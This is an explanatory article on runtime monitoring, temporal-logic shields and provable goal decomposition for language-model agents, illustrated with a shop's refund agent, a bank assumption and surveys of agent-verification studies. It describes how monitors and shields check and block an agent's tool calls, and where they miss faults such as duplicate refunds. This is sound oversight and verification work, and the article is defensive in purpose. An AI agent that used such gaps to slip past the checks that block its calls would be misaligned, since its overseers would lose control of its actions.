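# Runtime Monitoring of Goals and Temporal-Logic Shields for Language-Model Agents

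## Goals, execution traces and the two times at which they can be checked

Runtime monitoring means checking a software system against its requirements while it runs. A program called a monitor reads the record of events as it grows and reports whether each requirement is satisfied, violated or still undecided. The main alternative is to prove before the system runs that no run can violate the requirement. Software engineers developed both methods on examples such as train control and ambulance dispatching, and since about 2025 a growing number of researchers have applied them to language-model agents.

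A language-model agent is a large language model that works in a loop with a set of tools, such as shell commands, database queries, a payment service or a mail program. The model reads the task and picks a tool. The surrounding software executes the call and returns the result to the model, which then picks the next call. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) note in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* that the model's reasoning has external effects only through the calls it issues. Most runtime safeguards therefore operate where calls leave the model and results come back.

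Most tasks take more than one call. To handle a product return, an agent might look up the order, compare it with the return policy, obtain an approval, issue the refund and write to the customer. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) calls a finite sequence of such actions a plan. Some agents write out the plan before they act, while others choose each step after seeing the result of the last. In either case the model generates the steps from statistical patterns in its training data rather than by sound inference, so a plan can read well and still put data access before authentication.

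### Goals, decompositions and domain assumptions

A goal is a statement of what should become or remain true in the world, whereas a plan is a list of actions. This idea of a goal comes from requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that deals with what a system is for. In *Engineering Requirements for System Reliability and Security*, van Lamsweerde defines a goal as a prescriptive statement of intent, and he counts the environment as part of the system along with the software. One such goal is "Train doors shall be closed while the train is moving", which a software controller, sensors and door motors must work together to meet.

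A naming convention helps distinguish goals from operations. In his slides on the same method, *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, van Lamsweerde (2003) advises analysts to name a goal with a past participle, for the state they want, and an operation with an infinitive, for the act that brings that state about. "Refund received" is a goal, and "issue refund" is an operation. An agent can carry out the operation but miss the goal, for instance when the payment service accepts the call but the bank later rejects the transfer.

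Decomposition divides a goal into subgoals that together are meant to achieve it. Requirements engineers call this refinement. They find subgoals by asking *how* the parent goal could be achieved, and they find the purpose behind a detailed requirement by asking *why* it is needed.

The subgoals are seldom enough by themselves, because most goals depend on things outside the software. Van Lamsweerde sorts these into two kinds. Domain properties are descriptions of the environment, such as "a train is moving if and only if its physical speed is non-null". Expectations are demands on people or devices, such as "passengers exit train when doors are open at their destination", and software cannot enforce them. A language-model agent relies on both and controls neither, so the single term *domain assumption* can cover them. (In requirements engineering the word "agent" covers passengers, sensors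 and any other active part of the system; here it means the language-model agent only.)

Take an online shop that lets an agent handle returns. The parent goal is that a valid return request leads to money back within 72 hours. The shop divides it into two subgoals:

- approval within 1 hour of the request
- a refund call within 1 hour of the approval.

Neither subgoal covers the bank, so the decomposition also needs the domain assumption that the money reaches the customer within 48 hours of the refund call. Van Lamsweerde's slides call this kind of decomposition milestone-driven. The analyst picks states on the way to the target, here the approval and the refund call, and makes a subgoal of reaching each one from the one before. The subgoals and domain assumptions *entail* the parent goal if it holds in every possible run that satisfies them. In the shop's case, the three time limits add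 up to 50 hours, which is within the parent goal's limit of 72.

The shop also has a separate rule to protect itself, which forbids any refund call before approval. A run can satisfy this rule without satisfying the parent goal, which serves the customer, and vice versa. For example, an agent that refunded every request immediately would get money to customers sooner, but it would break the rule and the shop would pay for returns it should have rejected.

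Who gives the approval also matters. If it comes from an automatic policy check, the agent can achieve the first subgoal largely on its own. If a supervisor has to approve each return personally, the subgoal also depends on the supervisor, and a careful analyst would add a domain assumption about how fast supervisors answer.

### Traces and predicates

A run's trace is the ordered record of its events. In Xiao and colleagues' system, each agent action takes one position in the trace, and the system adds a tool's result to the record of the call that produced it. This is enough to check rules about the order of calls. To check the refund goal, the trace must record the customer's request, the approval, the refund call and the arrival of the money, each with its time. If the trace ended with the agent's session, it would usually stop a day or two before the money arrived.

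Deadlines are also difficult to check because they can pass without any event. In *Runtime Monitoring and Resolution of Probabilistic Obstacles to System Goals*, Cailliau and van Lamsweerde observe the system at regular intervals, for example once a second, so that the record shows time passing. The shop could observe far less often, since an error of a few minutes hardly matters in 72 hours, but it would still need a clock that runs when nothing else happens.

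A predicate is a yes-or-no test on an event or on the state, such as whether the agent has called the refund tool, whether the amount is at most 42 dollars, whether the caller holds the right permission, or whether the agent has made more than five calls. Xiao and colleagues use such tests and require them to be deterministic, so that the same call in the same session state always gets the same answer and no language model helps decide it. The monitor can evaluate most predicates before the tool executes, but it can only evaluate those on a tool's result once the result is available.

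The refund example needs four predicates: *valid request*, *approval*, *refund call* and *money back*. Only *refund call* describes the agent's own action. The other three depend on records that somebody else keeps, and the logic does not check those records. If the test for *approval* were a search for the word "approved" in an email, a message reading "not yet approved" would pass, and every formula containing *approval* would use the wrong value.

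### The temporal operators and two goal patterns

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a logic for statements about the order of events in a run. It goes back to work by Amir Pnueli in 1977. The formulas here use four of its operators, including one with a time limit that comes from the real-time versions of the logic:

- **Always P** (□P): P holds now and at every later moment.
- **Eventually P** (◇P): P holds now or at some later moment, however late.
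- **Eventually P within d** (◇≤d P): P holds at some moment no more than d from now.
- **P unless N** (P W N): P holds from now on, up to the moment when N holds, and if N never holds then P holds for good.

Formally, a goal is true or false at a given position in a history of states. "Always P" is true at position *i* if P is true at every position *j* ≥ *i*. "Eventually P within d" is true at *i* if P is true at some *j* ≥ *i* and the time between the two positions is at most *d*.

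The operator "until" is easy to confuse with "unless", but "P until N" also requires N to occur eventually. Suppose the shop turns down a request, so the run contains neither an approval nor a refund. That run satisfies "no refund call unless approval" but violates "no refund call until approval", because the approval never came. Xiao and colleagues give an example of a refund contract of the stricter kind, which requires an approval, forbids refunds before it, and caps the amount.

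Most goals follow one of two patterns, so analysts don't have to write formulas from scratch. An **Achieve** goal has the form □(C → ◇T), which means that whenever condition C holds, target T eventually holds. The goal can also set a deadline for T, as in van Lamsweerde's example of a train on one block of track that has to reach the next block within a set time. A **Maintain** goal has the form □(C → G), which means that whenever C holds, the good condition G also holds. The closed train doors are an example. When G is the absence of something, as in "no two trains on the same block", requirements engineers also call the goal an Avoid goal.

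In van Lamsweerde's slides, Achieve goals generate behaviour and Maintain goals restrict it. An agent that does nothing follows the shop's rule against issuing refunds before approval, because it issues no refunds, but it fails every customer with a valid return.

With these patterns the whole example fits in five lines.

| Statement | In words | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Parent goal | A valid request leads to money back within 72 hours | □(valid request → ◇≤72h money back) |
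| Subgoal 1 | A valid request leads to approval within 1 hour | □(valid request → ◇≤1h approval) |
| Subgoal 2 | Approval leads to a refund call within 1 hour | □(approval → ◇≤1h refund call) |
| Domain assumption | A refund call leads to money back within 48 hours | □(refund call → ◇≤48h money back) |
| Rule | No refund call before approval | (not refund call) W approval |

Each formula applies to one order at a time. A shop with forty open returns needs forty copies of each formula. Otherwise, an approval for one customer would allow a refund to another.

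### Safety, liveness and the three verdicts

The kind of requirement determines whether a monitor can ever report a breach. *Defining Liveness* describes a safety property as a requirement that prohibits a "bad thing", and if the bad thing occurs during a run, "there is an identifiable point at which this can be recognized". The shop's rule is a safety property because the first refund call without prior approval is such a point, and nothing afterwards can undo the breach.

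A liveness property requires that something eventually happens, such as "the customer eventually gets the money back". No unfinished run can refute it, even if the customer has waited for three years, because the event may still happen.

The distinction between Maintain and Achieve goals does not match the one between safety and liveness properties, because an Achieve goal with a deadline is a safety property. "Money back within 72 hours" is such a goal, since failure is certain once 72 hours have passed without payment. The same applies to both subgoals and to the domain assumption. A time limit makes a goal stricter and also allows a monitor with a clock to detect a violation, which no monitor could do without the limit.

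Some requirements have both a safety part and a liveness part. For example, "no refund call until approval" means that no refund call comes before approval (safety) and that approval eventually comes (liveness). In general, any property of runs that LTL can express is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property.

A monitor sees only the beginning of a run, so two verdicts are too few for it. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, give it three:

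- **satisfied**, if the formula comes out true whatever follows
- **violated**, if the formula comes out false whatever follows
- **undecided**, if some continuations would make it true and others false.

Their example is a program in which nothing bad may happen before an initialisation step. The verdict becomes permanently "violated" if the bad event comes first, and permanently "satisfied" if the initialisation does. Before either event, the verdict is "undecided". Bauer and colleagues argue that a monitor with only two truth values would be misleading here, because its users could not tell a requirement that is safely met from one that the program may still break. Their construction turns a formula into a small state machine that gives a final verdict at the earliest event that determines it.

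Suppose the shop's agent does everything on time but the bank is slow. The customer sends one valid request, the agent obtains one approval and makes one refund call, and the money arrives only after 80 hours.

| Time since request | What happens | Subgoal 1 | Subgoal 2 | Rule | Domain assumption | Parent goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 h | Request arrives | undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided |
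| 40 min | Approval | satisfied | undecided | satisfied | undecided | undecided |
| 1 h 30 min | Refund call | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied | undecided | undecided |
| just after 49 h 30 min | No money yet | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied | violated | undecided |
| just after 72 h | No money yet | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied | violated | violated |

The payment at hour 80 does not change anything in the last row. The "satisfied" verdicts in the table assume that the order has no second request, approval or refund call. If a new request could always come in, a formula that begins with "always" could never reach "satisfied" during the run, because the next request would set a new deadline.

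"Undecided" covers different situations, and some systems divide it further. Xiao and colleagues separate undecided runs that would satisfy the formula if they stopped now from those that would violate it. For example, an agent may be required to send a confirmation after every refund, with no time limit. After a refund without a confirmation, the requirement is pending, because a run that stopped there would violate it but the agent can still send the message. If the session closes first, the requirement has failed, because Xiao and colleagues use a version of LTL for finite traces, in which "eventually" means before the end of the session.

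### Before the run and during it

A check before the run covers every possible run. Bauer and colleagues describe model checking, the best-known automatic method of this kind, as an examination of all executions of a system, for which the engineer needs a precise description of that system. A check during the run determines only whether the run in progress is permitted. It needs no description of how the system works inside, which suits a language model, since nobody can list in advance all the calls it might make.

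A proof about a decomposition avoids part of this difficulty because it doesn't depend on what the model will do. It shows only that the parent goal follows if the agent meets its subgoals and the domain assumptions are true. The shop can therefore complete the proof before choosing a model. Whether the agent meets its subgoals and whether banks pay within 48 hours are separate questions.

A shield is a monitor that checks an action before it is carried out and can block or replace it. If the agent proposes a refund call 20 minutes after the request and the trace contains no approval, an ordinary monitor reports a violation after the call has been sent. A shield checks the call first, finds that it would violate the rule, and stops it from reaching the payment service. Monitors can also check the record of a finished run, which helps with audits and with comparing agents but is too late to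 prevent the refund.

Some faults can be found before the run, some only during it, and some at neither time. If the shop had allowed 24 hours for the approval and another 24 for the refund call, the limits would have added up to 96 hours with the bank's 48, and a check on paper would have exposed the flaw before the first customer wrote in. The slow bank in the table is a fault that shows only during the run, because the reasoning behind the decomposition was sound but one of its assumptions turned out to be false. If the agent refunds the same order twice after a proper approval, neither a proof nor a monitor built on the five formulas would find anything wrong, since the customer has the money in time, the approval came before both calls, and all five formulas hold.

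## The case for proving a goal decomposition before execution

Some of an agent's mistakes are permanent. If the shop's agent has paid a fraudster, a monitor can report the payment but cannot recover the money. A proof of the goal decomposition is completed before the agent's first action, and it covers every run that satisfies its premises, including runs too rare for any test to produce.

Faults found early are also cheaper to fix. Van Lamsweerde cites Barry Boehm's 1981 estimate that correcting a requirements error late can cost up to 200 times as much as correcting it during requirements engineering. The estimate predates language models, and an agent's operator can change a time limit in minutes, but the change doesn't help customers whose refunds have already gone wrong.

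### Three conditions on a correct decomposition

KAOS ("Keep All Objectives Satisfied") is the requirements method that van Lamsweerde and colleagues have developed since the early 1990s. In KAOS, subgoals G₁ to Gₙ correctly decompose a parent goal G, given the known properties of the domain (Dom), if they meet three conditions. The symbol ⊨ means "entails".

- Completeness: G₁, …, Gₙ, Dom ⊨ G. No run satisfies all the subgoals and domain properties but fails the parent.
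- Consistency: G₁, …, Gₙ, Dom ⊭ false. At least one run satisfies them all together.
- Minimality: if the analyst removes any one subgoal, the remaining ones and Dom no longer entail G.

Consistency matters because contradictory premises entail every statement, so a proof from them is worthless. But consistent rules can still be impossible to follow when a valid request arrives. Suppose the shop's fraud department forbids approving a return in the first two hours, while subgoal 1 requires approval within one hour. Nobody can then handle a valid request correctly, yet the two rules are formally consistent because a run without any valid requests satisfies both. The parent goal also follows, but only because no permitted run contains a valid request. To catch this, an analyst has to check that at least one permitted run does contain one.

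Minimality excludes requirements that contribute nothing to the goal. The shop's rule against refunds before approval would fail this test, since customers get their money within 72 hours with or without it. The rule belongs under a different parent goal, such as "the shop pays only for returns that its policy covers".

The completeness condition closely resembles one from the work of Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave, which Mylopoulos (2013) summarises in *Requirements Models at Design- and Runtime* as E, S ⊢ R. One must be able to deduce the requirements R from the specification S and the properties E of the environment. A requirement expresses what the customer wants, while a specification is "intended to be directly implementable" (University of Waterloo, *Terminology*).

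Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* gives the example of a car with an automatic handbrake. The requirement is that the handbrake releases when the motor speeds up. The software can access the motor and brake only through a sensor reading and a control signal, so its specification is to set the signal to "off" when the reading is "up". The example assumes that the reading is "up" exactly when the motor is speeding up, and that the signal is "off" exactly when the brake is released. Under these assumptions, replacing each variable in the specification with its physical counterpart gives the requirement.

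Such arguments can be stacked into a tree with specifications and assumptions at the bottom. For example, the handbrake requirement helps establish a higher one, that the brake releases exactly when the driver wants to start. The KAOS conditions apply to each branching of the tree, and Jackson and Zave's formula connects the bottom to the top. In the shop's case, the refund call within an hour of approval is part of S, and the bank's 48 hours are part of E.

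### Patterns that need only one proof

An analyst could give every decomposition to a theorem prover, a program that constructs or checks formal proofs. Van Lamsweerde considers this a heavyweight option because the prover requires an expert user and a failed proof attempt gives no real clue about what is missing.

*Formal Refinement Patterns for Goal-Driven Requirements Elaboration* (Darimont and van Lamsweerde, 1996) catalogues common ways of dividing a goal into subgoals, written as patterns with placeholders. Each pattern needs to be proved only once. Analysts can then fill in the placeholders for their own system and reuse the proof.

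The milestone pattern is the one behind the refund example. It has a starting condition C, a milestone M and a target T:

- □(C → ◇M)
- □(M → ◇T)
- therefore □(C → ◇T).

The proof is short. Whenever C holds, M holds at the same time or later, and whenever M holds, T holds at the same time or later. So whenever C holds, T holds at the same time or later. If the first step has a deadline of *a* and the second of *b*, the conclusion has a deadline of *a* + *b*.

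Another pattern, for decomposition by cases, shows how easily people leave out a subgoal. Suppose the goal is that a train on one block of track eventually reaches the next block. An analyst might propose only two subgoals: the signal eventually turns to "go", and a train that is on the block when the signal shows "go" eventually moves on. The pattern also includes a third subgoal, that the train stays on its block until it reaches the next one.

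The third subgoal completes the proof. Either the train eventually reaches the next block, and the goal holds, or it stays where it is forever. If it stays, it's still there when the signal turns to "go", and the second subgoal then requires it to reach the next block. Without the third subgoal, the train could roll backwards before the signal changes, because the other two subgoals don't rule that out.

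*Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, a 2004 keynote paper by van Lamsweerde, reports on about 20 industrial projects that used the KAOS method, in fields from air traffic control to supermarket discounts. Seven of the models contained between 56 and 640 goals. Most of the projects used no formal analysis, but he found that the patterns helped even informally, by pointing out missing goals. This evidence comes from the method's own developer, without a comparison group, and it supports using the patterns as checklists more than it supports the proofs.

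### The refund proof

The parent goal is that anyone who makes a valid request gets their money back within 72 hours. The proof starts with an arbitrary run that satisfies both subgoals and the domain assumption, and an arbitrary moment *i* in that run at which a valid request arrives.

1. By subgoal 1, approval comes at some moment *j*, at most 1 hour after *i*.
2. Subgoal 2 applies whenever there is an approval, so it applies at *j*. A refund call follows at some moment *k*, at most 1 hour after *j*.
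3. By the domain assumption, the money arrives at some moment *l*, at most 48 hours after *k*.
4. The four moments come in this order, so the intervals add up. From *i* to *l* is at most 1 + 1 + 48 = 50 hours.
5. Since 50 is less than 72, the money arrives in time. The argument works for any *i*, so the parent goal holds throughout the run.

This applies the milestone pattern twice. Step 4 relies on the definition of time in van Lamsweerde and Letier's *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, where the positions in a run are whole numbers and the distance between two positions is their difference multiplied by a fixed unit.

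The five steps cover every combination of delays within the limits and leave 22 hours to spare. The parent goal would still follow if the bank took 70 hours instead of 48, or if supervisors took 23 hours instead of 1 to approve a return. A shop can use these numbers when negotiating with a payment provider.

Without the domain assumption, the subgoals do not entail the parent goal. In one possible run, the request arrives at hour 0, the approval comes after 40 minutes, and after an hour and a half the agent sends the refund to an account that the customer closed last month. Both subgoals hold, but the parent goal fails because the money never arrives.

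The other premises are just as necessary. Without subgoal 1, nobody needs to look at the request, and without subgoal 2, the agent can obtain the approval and then do nothing.

Software can search for runs in which the subgoals and domain properties hold but the parent goal fails. The analyst combines the subgoals and domain properties with the negation of the parent goal and gives the result to a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true. Any solution is such a run. Van Lamsweerde describes the FAUST tool, which does this for KAOS models. The user chooses which objects to include, such as particular trains and blocks, and the maximum length of a run. For the incomplete train decomposition, FAUST produced a run in which the train goes back to the previous block.

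Because the solver searches only runs up to a fixed length, it can miss violations that occur later. If the shop searched only runs of up to 48 hours, it would find no violation of a 72-hour deadline, however bad the decomposition. A solver of this kind can find faults, but finding none does not prove the decomposition correct, whereas the five steps above hold for runs of any length.

### Searching for obstacles before the run

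The proof assumes the bank's 48 hours, so someone still has to check whether that figure is realistic. Van Lamsweerde and Letier observe that first drafts of goals and assumptions tend to be too ideal. One of their examples is a scientific journal that wants reviews back within four weeks. That goal can fail if the request gets lost, the reviewer has the wrong deadline in mind, or the author's file doesn't open.

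In KAOS, such a condition is called an obstacle, and the analyst searches for obstacles to every leaf goal (a goal at the bottom of the tree), including the expectations about people and devices. For O to be an obstacle to a goal G, O and the domain properties must together entail that G fails, the domain properties must not rule O out, and the environment must be able to bring O about.

The search works backwards from the negated goal. The analyst looks for a domain property that would explain the negation, replaces the effect in that property with its cause, and repeats this until the causes are concrete enough for an expert to judge how likely and how serious they are.

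Van Lamsweerde demonstrates the procedure on an aircraft accident at Warsaw. The autopilot had to enable reverse thrust when the plane was moving on the runway. It could not observe that directly, so it relied on whether the wheels were turning, assuming that they turn whenever the plane is moving on the runway. Negating this assumption gives a plane that moves on the runway while its wheels do not turn. A relevant domain property is that wheels do not turn during aquaplaning, when a film of water lifts the tyres off the ground. Replacing the effect, wheels that do not turn, with its cause, aquaplaning, gives the obstacle of a plane aquaplaning on the runway.

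This reconstruction came after the accident, when the analyst knew which property to look for. It shows that the procedure can reach the right answer, but not that a team would have found it beforehand. In the more ordinary case of the handbrake, a motor also speeds up when the air conditioning starts, so on a hot day the brake could release when the driver doesn't want to move.

For the shop, the negated assumption is a refund call followed by 48 hours without money. If the bank makes no transfers on public holidays, one obstacle is a refund call on the evening before a long holiday weekend. The closed account is another. The shop can respond in several ways:

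- Prevent the obstacle, for example by checking the account before the refund call.
- Replace the bank transfer with a payment method that works on holidays.
- Weaken the goal and promise the money within a number of working days.

Whatever it chooses, it has to repeat the proof. If the holiday weekend extends the bank's limit to 120 hours, the total is 122 hours, and the 72-hour promise no longer follows.

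An analyst can also check whether a list of obstacles is complete by proving that the goal holds whenever none of them occurs. This completeness is relative to the written domain properties, so the goal can still fail if a property is false or missing.

### What researchers have proved about language-model plans

Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies on the safety of language-model agents and found that 15 of them use methods that work before execution. In one approach, by Ramani and colleagues, a language model translates a written plan into a Kripke structure, a graph whose nodes are states labelled with the predicates true in them and whose edges are the possible steps between states. The rule the plan must follow is expressed as an LTL formula, and a model checker tests every path through the graph against it.

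Ramani and colleagues tested this on PlanBench, a set of planning problems, using GPT-5 as the translator. The system reached an F1 score of 96.3% at deciding whether a plan conformed to its specification (F1 combines the share of positive verdicts that are right with the share of actual positives found). Dantas and colleagues point out that nobody verified whether the graphs matched the plans' meaning, and a mistranslated plan can pass even if the check itself has no errors.

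AgentProof (2026) avoids that translation by starting from the workflow graph a developer has already defined, which sets the steps that can follow each one. It extracts the graph from programs written in four common agent frameworks and checks it against temporal rules. Of 18 workflows, 27% had structural defects and 55% failed a rule about human gates, the points where a person has to step in. The check took less than a second for graphs of up to 5,000 nodes. The sample is small and the study is a preprint, but the result is good evidence for checking early, because the faults were common and finding them was quick and put nobody at risk.

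Model checking can also account for a language model's unpredictability. AgentVerify (2026) treats the language model as a component that may return any answer and places it inside a finite-state machine. The checker tests whether the rules on memory, tool use and human involvement hold for every answer the machine allows.

VeriGuard, a Google system from 2025, applies proof to the safeguard itself. It generates a policy for the agent's behaviour as code, verifies that code offline, and then uses it to monitor the run. Dantas and colleagues class it as theorem proving, by which they mean deductive verification against formal contracts. A contract states what must hold before a piece of code runs and what the code then guarantees. For the shop, such a proof could show that the policy code rejects every refund call without an approval, but not that customers get their money.

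The work on plans has the same limitation. Dantas and colleagues define verification as deciding whether a plan satisfies a safety property, and they describe the systems above as checking a plan, a workflow or a piece of policy code in this sense. None of their descriptions includes a check that a set of subgoals and domain assumptions entails a parent goal.

An existing model checker could also test whether this particular plan, together with the assumption about the bank, achieves the parent goal. The shop would use that goal as the property and add the bank to the graph, with transfers that take any time up to 48 hours.

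Planning languages such as PDDL come closer to this, because they list the preconditions and effects of every action, and a validator can confirm that a plan reaches its goal state. But they leave the domain assumptions implicit in the effects. If the shop lists "money back" as an effect of "issue refund", every plan that issues a refund succeeds by definition, and the assumption that the bank will transfer the money is never stated.

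Plan length also limits proofs about plans. According to Dantas and colleagues, existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, and exhaustive checking becomes intractable as plans grow longer. Most methods that work before execution also need a finite graph fixed in advance, so they cannot handle agents that choose their steps as they go. A proof about a decomposition largely avoids both problems. The refund proof would have the same five steps even if the agent needed three hundred calls to obtain one approval.

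## The case for monitoring requirements while a system runs

The refund proof protects the shop's customers only while its premises are true. If the bank's transfers start taking 80 hours, customers can no longer count on getting their refunds within 72 hours, and the shop may not notice until they complain.

Stephen Fickas and Martin Feather addressed this problem in *Requirements Monitoring in Dynamic Environments* (1995), which Sawyer, Bencomo and colleagues call seminal in *Requirements-Aware Systems*. *An Automated Approach to Monitoring and Diagnosing Requirements* (Wang, McIlraith and colleagues, 2007) describes the technique as linking each requirement to the assumptions behind it and to remedies to use if an assumption proves false. Analysts write the assumptions in FLEA (Formal Language for Expressing Assumptions), and a monitor checks them while the system runs. When an assumption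 fails, the requirement counts as failed too, and the system carries out the remedy.

For the shop, the requirement is that the customer gets the money back within 72 hours, the assumption is that the bank takes at most 48 hours, and the remedy might be to contact the bank. In the slow-bank run described earlier, the assumption failed at 49.5 hours and the requirement at 72. If the shop had monitored only the requirement, it would have learned of the delay after missing the deadline. Monitoring the assumption as well would have given it 22.5 hours to act.

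The goal can still be met when an assumption is false. If the money had arrived at hour 60, the bank would have missed its limit, but the customer would still have had the refund on time. The proof shows that the subgoals and the assumption are together sufficient for the goal, but it doesn't show that they are necessary. Treating the requirement as failed as soon as an assumption fails is therefore cautious, and in a decomposition with 22 hours to spare it would trigger some unnecessary remedies.

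Feather, Fickas and two researchers from the KAOS project took up monitoring in *Reconciling System Requirements and Runtime Behavior* (1998). One of the KAOS researchers, van Lamsweerde, later summarised the work as monitoring "goal violation scenarios at run time". In the shop's case, one such scenario is that a valid request is approved and the refund call is made, but no money arrives within 72 hours.

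### Adjusting the system or weakening the requirement

When a monitor finds a deviation, the system can change its behaviour to meet the requirement, or its owners can weaken the requirement. The workshop where Feather and colleagues presented their paper offered contributors a shared case study, van Lamsweerde's *The Meeting Scheduler System*, which allows both responses.

The organiser of a meeting asks each participant which dates in a given range they cannot attend and which they would prefer. The software then looks for a date that nobody has excluded. If there is none, the organiser can extend the range, or a participant can free up a date or withdraw from the meeting. The software also has to obtain replies from people who don't answer promptly.

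Suppose the designers of a meeting scheduler assumed that everyone replies within three days, and on the fourth day one of eight participants has not answered. The software could change its behaviour without changing the requirement, by sending a reminder or phoning instead of emailing. The organiser could also pick a date without the missing reply, which weakens the requirement because the date may not suit everyone. The monitor reports the same deviation in both cases, and it cannot determine whether the meeting is worth holding without the eighth person.

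Sawyer and colleagues judged that researchers had made significant progress on monitoring, but that work on corrective action was "still in its infancy". In one of their examples, a web service has become too slow, and the system could switch to another with the same function, but the replacement might cost more or be less secure. As part of a research agenda, they propose keeping the goal model in memory so that the running system could work out which goals a false assumption affects and compare the alternatives.

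The shop would face similar trade-offs. A second bank transfer at 49.5 hours could arrive too late, because it may take another 48 hours and only 22.5 remain. An instant card payment would arrive in time, but if the first transfer then came through as well, the customer would be refunded twice, which none of the five formulas forbids. This remedy therefore needs its own rule, such as requiring the agent to cancel the first transfer before it pays again. Weakening the requirement is simpler, since the shop only has to write to the customer promising the money by the end of the week, but the customer would not get the money any sooner.

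### Finding the task that failed

Remedies written in advance work for problems the analyst expected. Wang and colleagues point out that FLEA targets environmental changes rather than system malfunctions, and that it needs no diagnosis because the analyst has already matched each assumption with a remedy. When the system malfunctions, someone first has to find out which step went wrong.

Their method reconstructs this from a log. It starts from a tree of goals with tasks at the bottom. An AND goal needs all of its parts, while an OR goal needs at least one. Every task and goal has a precondition, which must be true before it starts, and an effect, which must be true after it ends. The analyst chooses which tasks and goals to monitor, and the log records whether their preconditions and effects are true, along with the tasks that ran.

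For a task *a* with precondition *p* and effect *q*, the rule for failure is:

failed(a, t+1) ↔ ran(a, t) ∧ (¬p(t) ∨ ¬q(t+1))

A task that ran at time *t* has failed if its precondition was false at that time or its effect was false at the next. A similar rule applies to a goal over the period from its first task to its last. Failures also propagate through the tree. An AND goal fails if and only if at least one of its parts fails, and an OR goal fails if and only if all of its parts fail.

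Wang and colleagues combine the goal tree, these rules and the log into one large logical formula and give it to a SAT solver. They use the solver after the run to look for an explanation, whereas FAUST, described earlier, uses one before the run to look for a flaw in the decomposition. The method finds all solutions to the formula, each of which marks every goal and task as failed or not failed in a way that fits the log.

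The running example is SquirrelMail, an open-source email program with 69,711 lines of code. The goal of sending an email involves loading a login form, logging in, showing the compose page, and sending the message. Showing the compose page is itself an AND goal with three tasks: show the form, enter the form, and start webmail. The monitor records the conditions of the compose-page goal as a whole, but not those of its individual tasks.

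| Task or goal | Precondition | Effect | In the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load login form | address entered | correct form | both true |
| Log in | correct form, mail server found | correct key | both true |
| Show compose page | correct key | webmail started | precondition true, effect false |
| Send message | webmail started | email sent | both false |

The diagnosis takes three steps:

1. All three tasks of "show compose page" ran, but webmail had not started afterwards, so this goal failed.
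2. "Send message" ran although webmail had not started, so this task failed too.
3. "Show compose page" is an AND goal, so at least one of its three tasks must have failed. Nothing in the log determines which.

The tool returns three sets of suspects, each containing "send message" and one of the three tasks. An engineer should probably check those three tasks first, because "send message" may not be faulty itself. It ran when webmail was unavailable, and the cause of that came earlier.

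To narrow the search, the analyst can monitor more tasks and run the program again. Wang and colleagues tested this on a simulated cash machine with 36 Java classes and about 5,000 lines of code. They planted an error in the task "update balance" and diagnosed it at five levels of monitoring, using part of the model with 19 goals and 23 tasks.

| Goals and tasks monitored | Sets of suspects | Total diagnosis time |
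|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1.032 s |
| 3 | 15 | 0.876 s |
| 6 | 11 | 0.781 s |
| 8 | 4 | 0.531 s |
| 11 | 1 | 0.392 s |

Monitoring 11 goals and tasks instead of only the top goal narrowed the possible faults from 20 tasks to the one that had failed. Diagnosis also became faster because the solver had fewer alternatives to list, although the reported times exclude the runtime overhead of the extra monitoring. The method saves further time by listing suspects individually instead of listing every possible combination, since 20 suspects can form more than a million (2²⁰ − 1).

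In a second experiment, the models grew from 50 to 1,000 goals and tasks, and diagnosis time rose from 0.453 to 3.750 seconds on a Pentium 4 computer. These times were possible because the formula included only the moments when the log showed a task running. When it included every moment, the computer ran out of memory on models with more than 400 goals and tasks. Speed is therefore unlikely to be a problem for a task as small as a refund. There is less evidence about accuracy, because the larger models were copies of the cash machine model joined together, and a single planted error is little basis for predicting how well the method would diagnose faults in a real system.

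Wang and colleagues advise light monitoring while the system works and more detailed monitoring after a failure. This suits a bug in fixed code, which remains on the next run. A language-model agent might choose different steps the next time, so the fault might not recur while the detailed monitoring is on. Logging every tool call from the start would be safer, and the software around the agent already handles each call.

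Wang and colleagues also assume that the analyst's goal tree and its conditions are correct and complete, and that a logged value changes only when one of the listed tasks or goals changes it. If a shop employee refunded a customer by hand, the solver would have to attribute the payment to one of the agent's tasks, or it would find no consistent explanation.

The failure rule also misses omissions, because it applies only to tasks that ran. If the agent obtains an approval and then stops, the refund task never starts, so the rule does not count it as failed. The shop's second subgoal does cover this case, because its one-hour limit runs out whether or not the agent acts. The diagnosis also takes place offline, so it cannot block a harmful call.

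### Requirements about other requirements

One late transfer does not tell the shop whether the bank's 48 hours have become unrealistic. For that it has to look at many refunds together, and each of the five formulas applies to only one order. Souza, Lapouchnian and colleagues (2011), in *Awareness Requirements for Adaptive Systems*, introduced a type of requirement for this purpose. An awareness requirement concerns the success or failure of another requirement, or the truth of a domain assumption. Their examples come from an ambulance dispatch system:

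- Entering the emergency information should never fail.
- The assumption that communication networks are working should hold 99% of the time.
- An ambulance should arrive within 10 minutes in 60% of cases and within 15 minutes in 80%, measured daily.
- The success rate for avoiding unnecessary extra ambulances should not fall two months in a row.

A further example requires the search of the call database to succeed 95% of the time over a week. Souza and colleagues write it as the pattern SuccessRate(G-SearchCallDB, 95%, 7d). They translate such patterns into a constraint language with temporal operators, where the core of a success rate is:

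always(succeed / (succeed + fail) > r)

Here *succeed* and *fail* are the numbers of successful and failed searches in the period, and *r* is the required rate. If 18 of 400 searches fail in a week, the rate is 382/400, or 95.5%, and the requirement holds. The timing of the check also matters, because if the monitor calculated the rate after every search, a failure on the first search of the week would make the rate 0% and immediately violate the requirement. Souza and colleagues' framework sends a signal at the start of each week to mark off the period to count.

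The shop could apply the same pattern to its domain assumption and require that the bank pay within 48 hours in 98% of cases over 30 days. If 9 of 400 transfers were late, the rate would be only 97.75%, and the shop would have grounds to complain to the bank, or to replace the 48 hours with a more realistic figure and repeat the proof. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde take a related approach and monitor the probability of obstacles to a goal.

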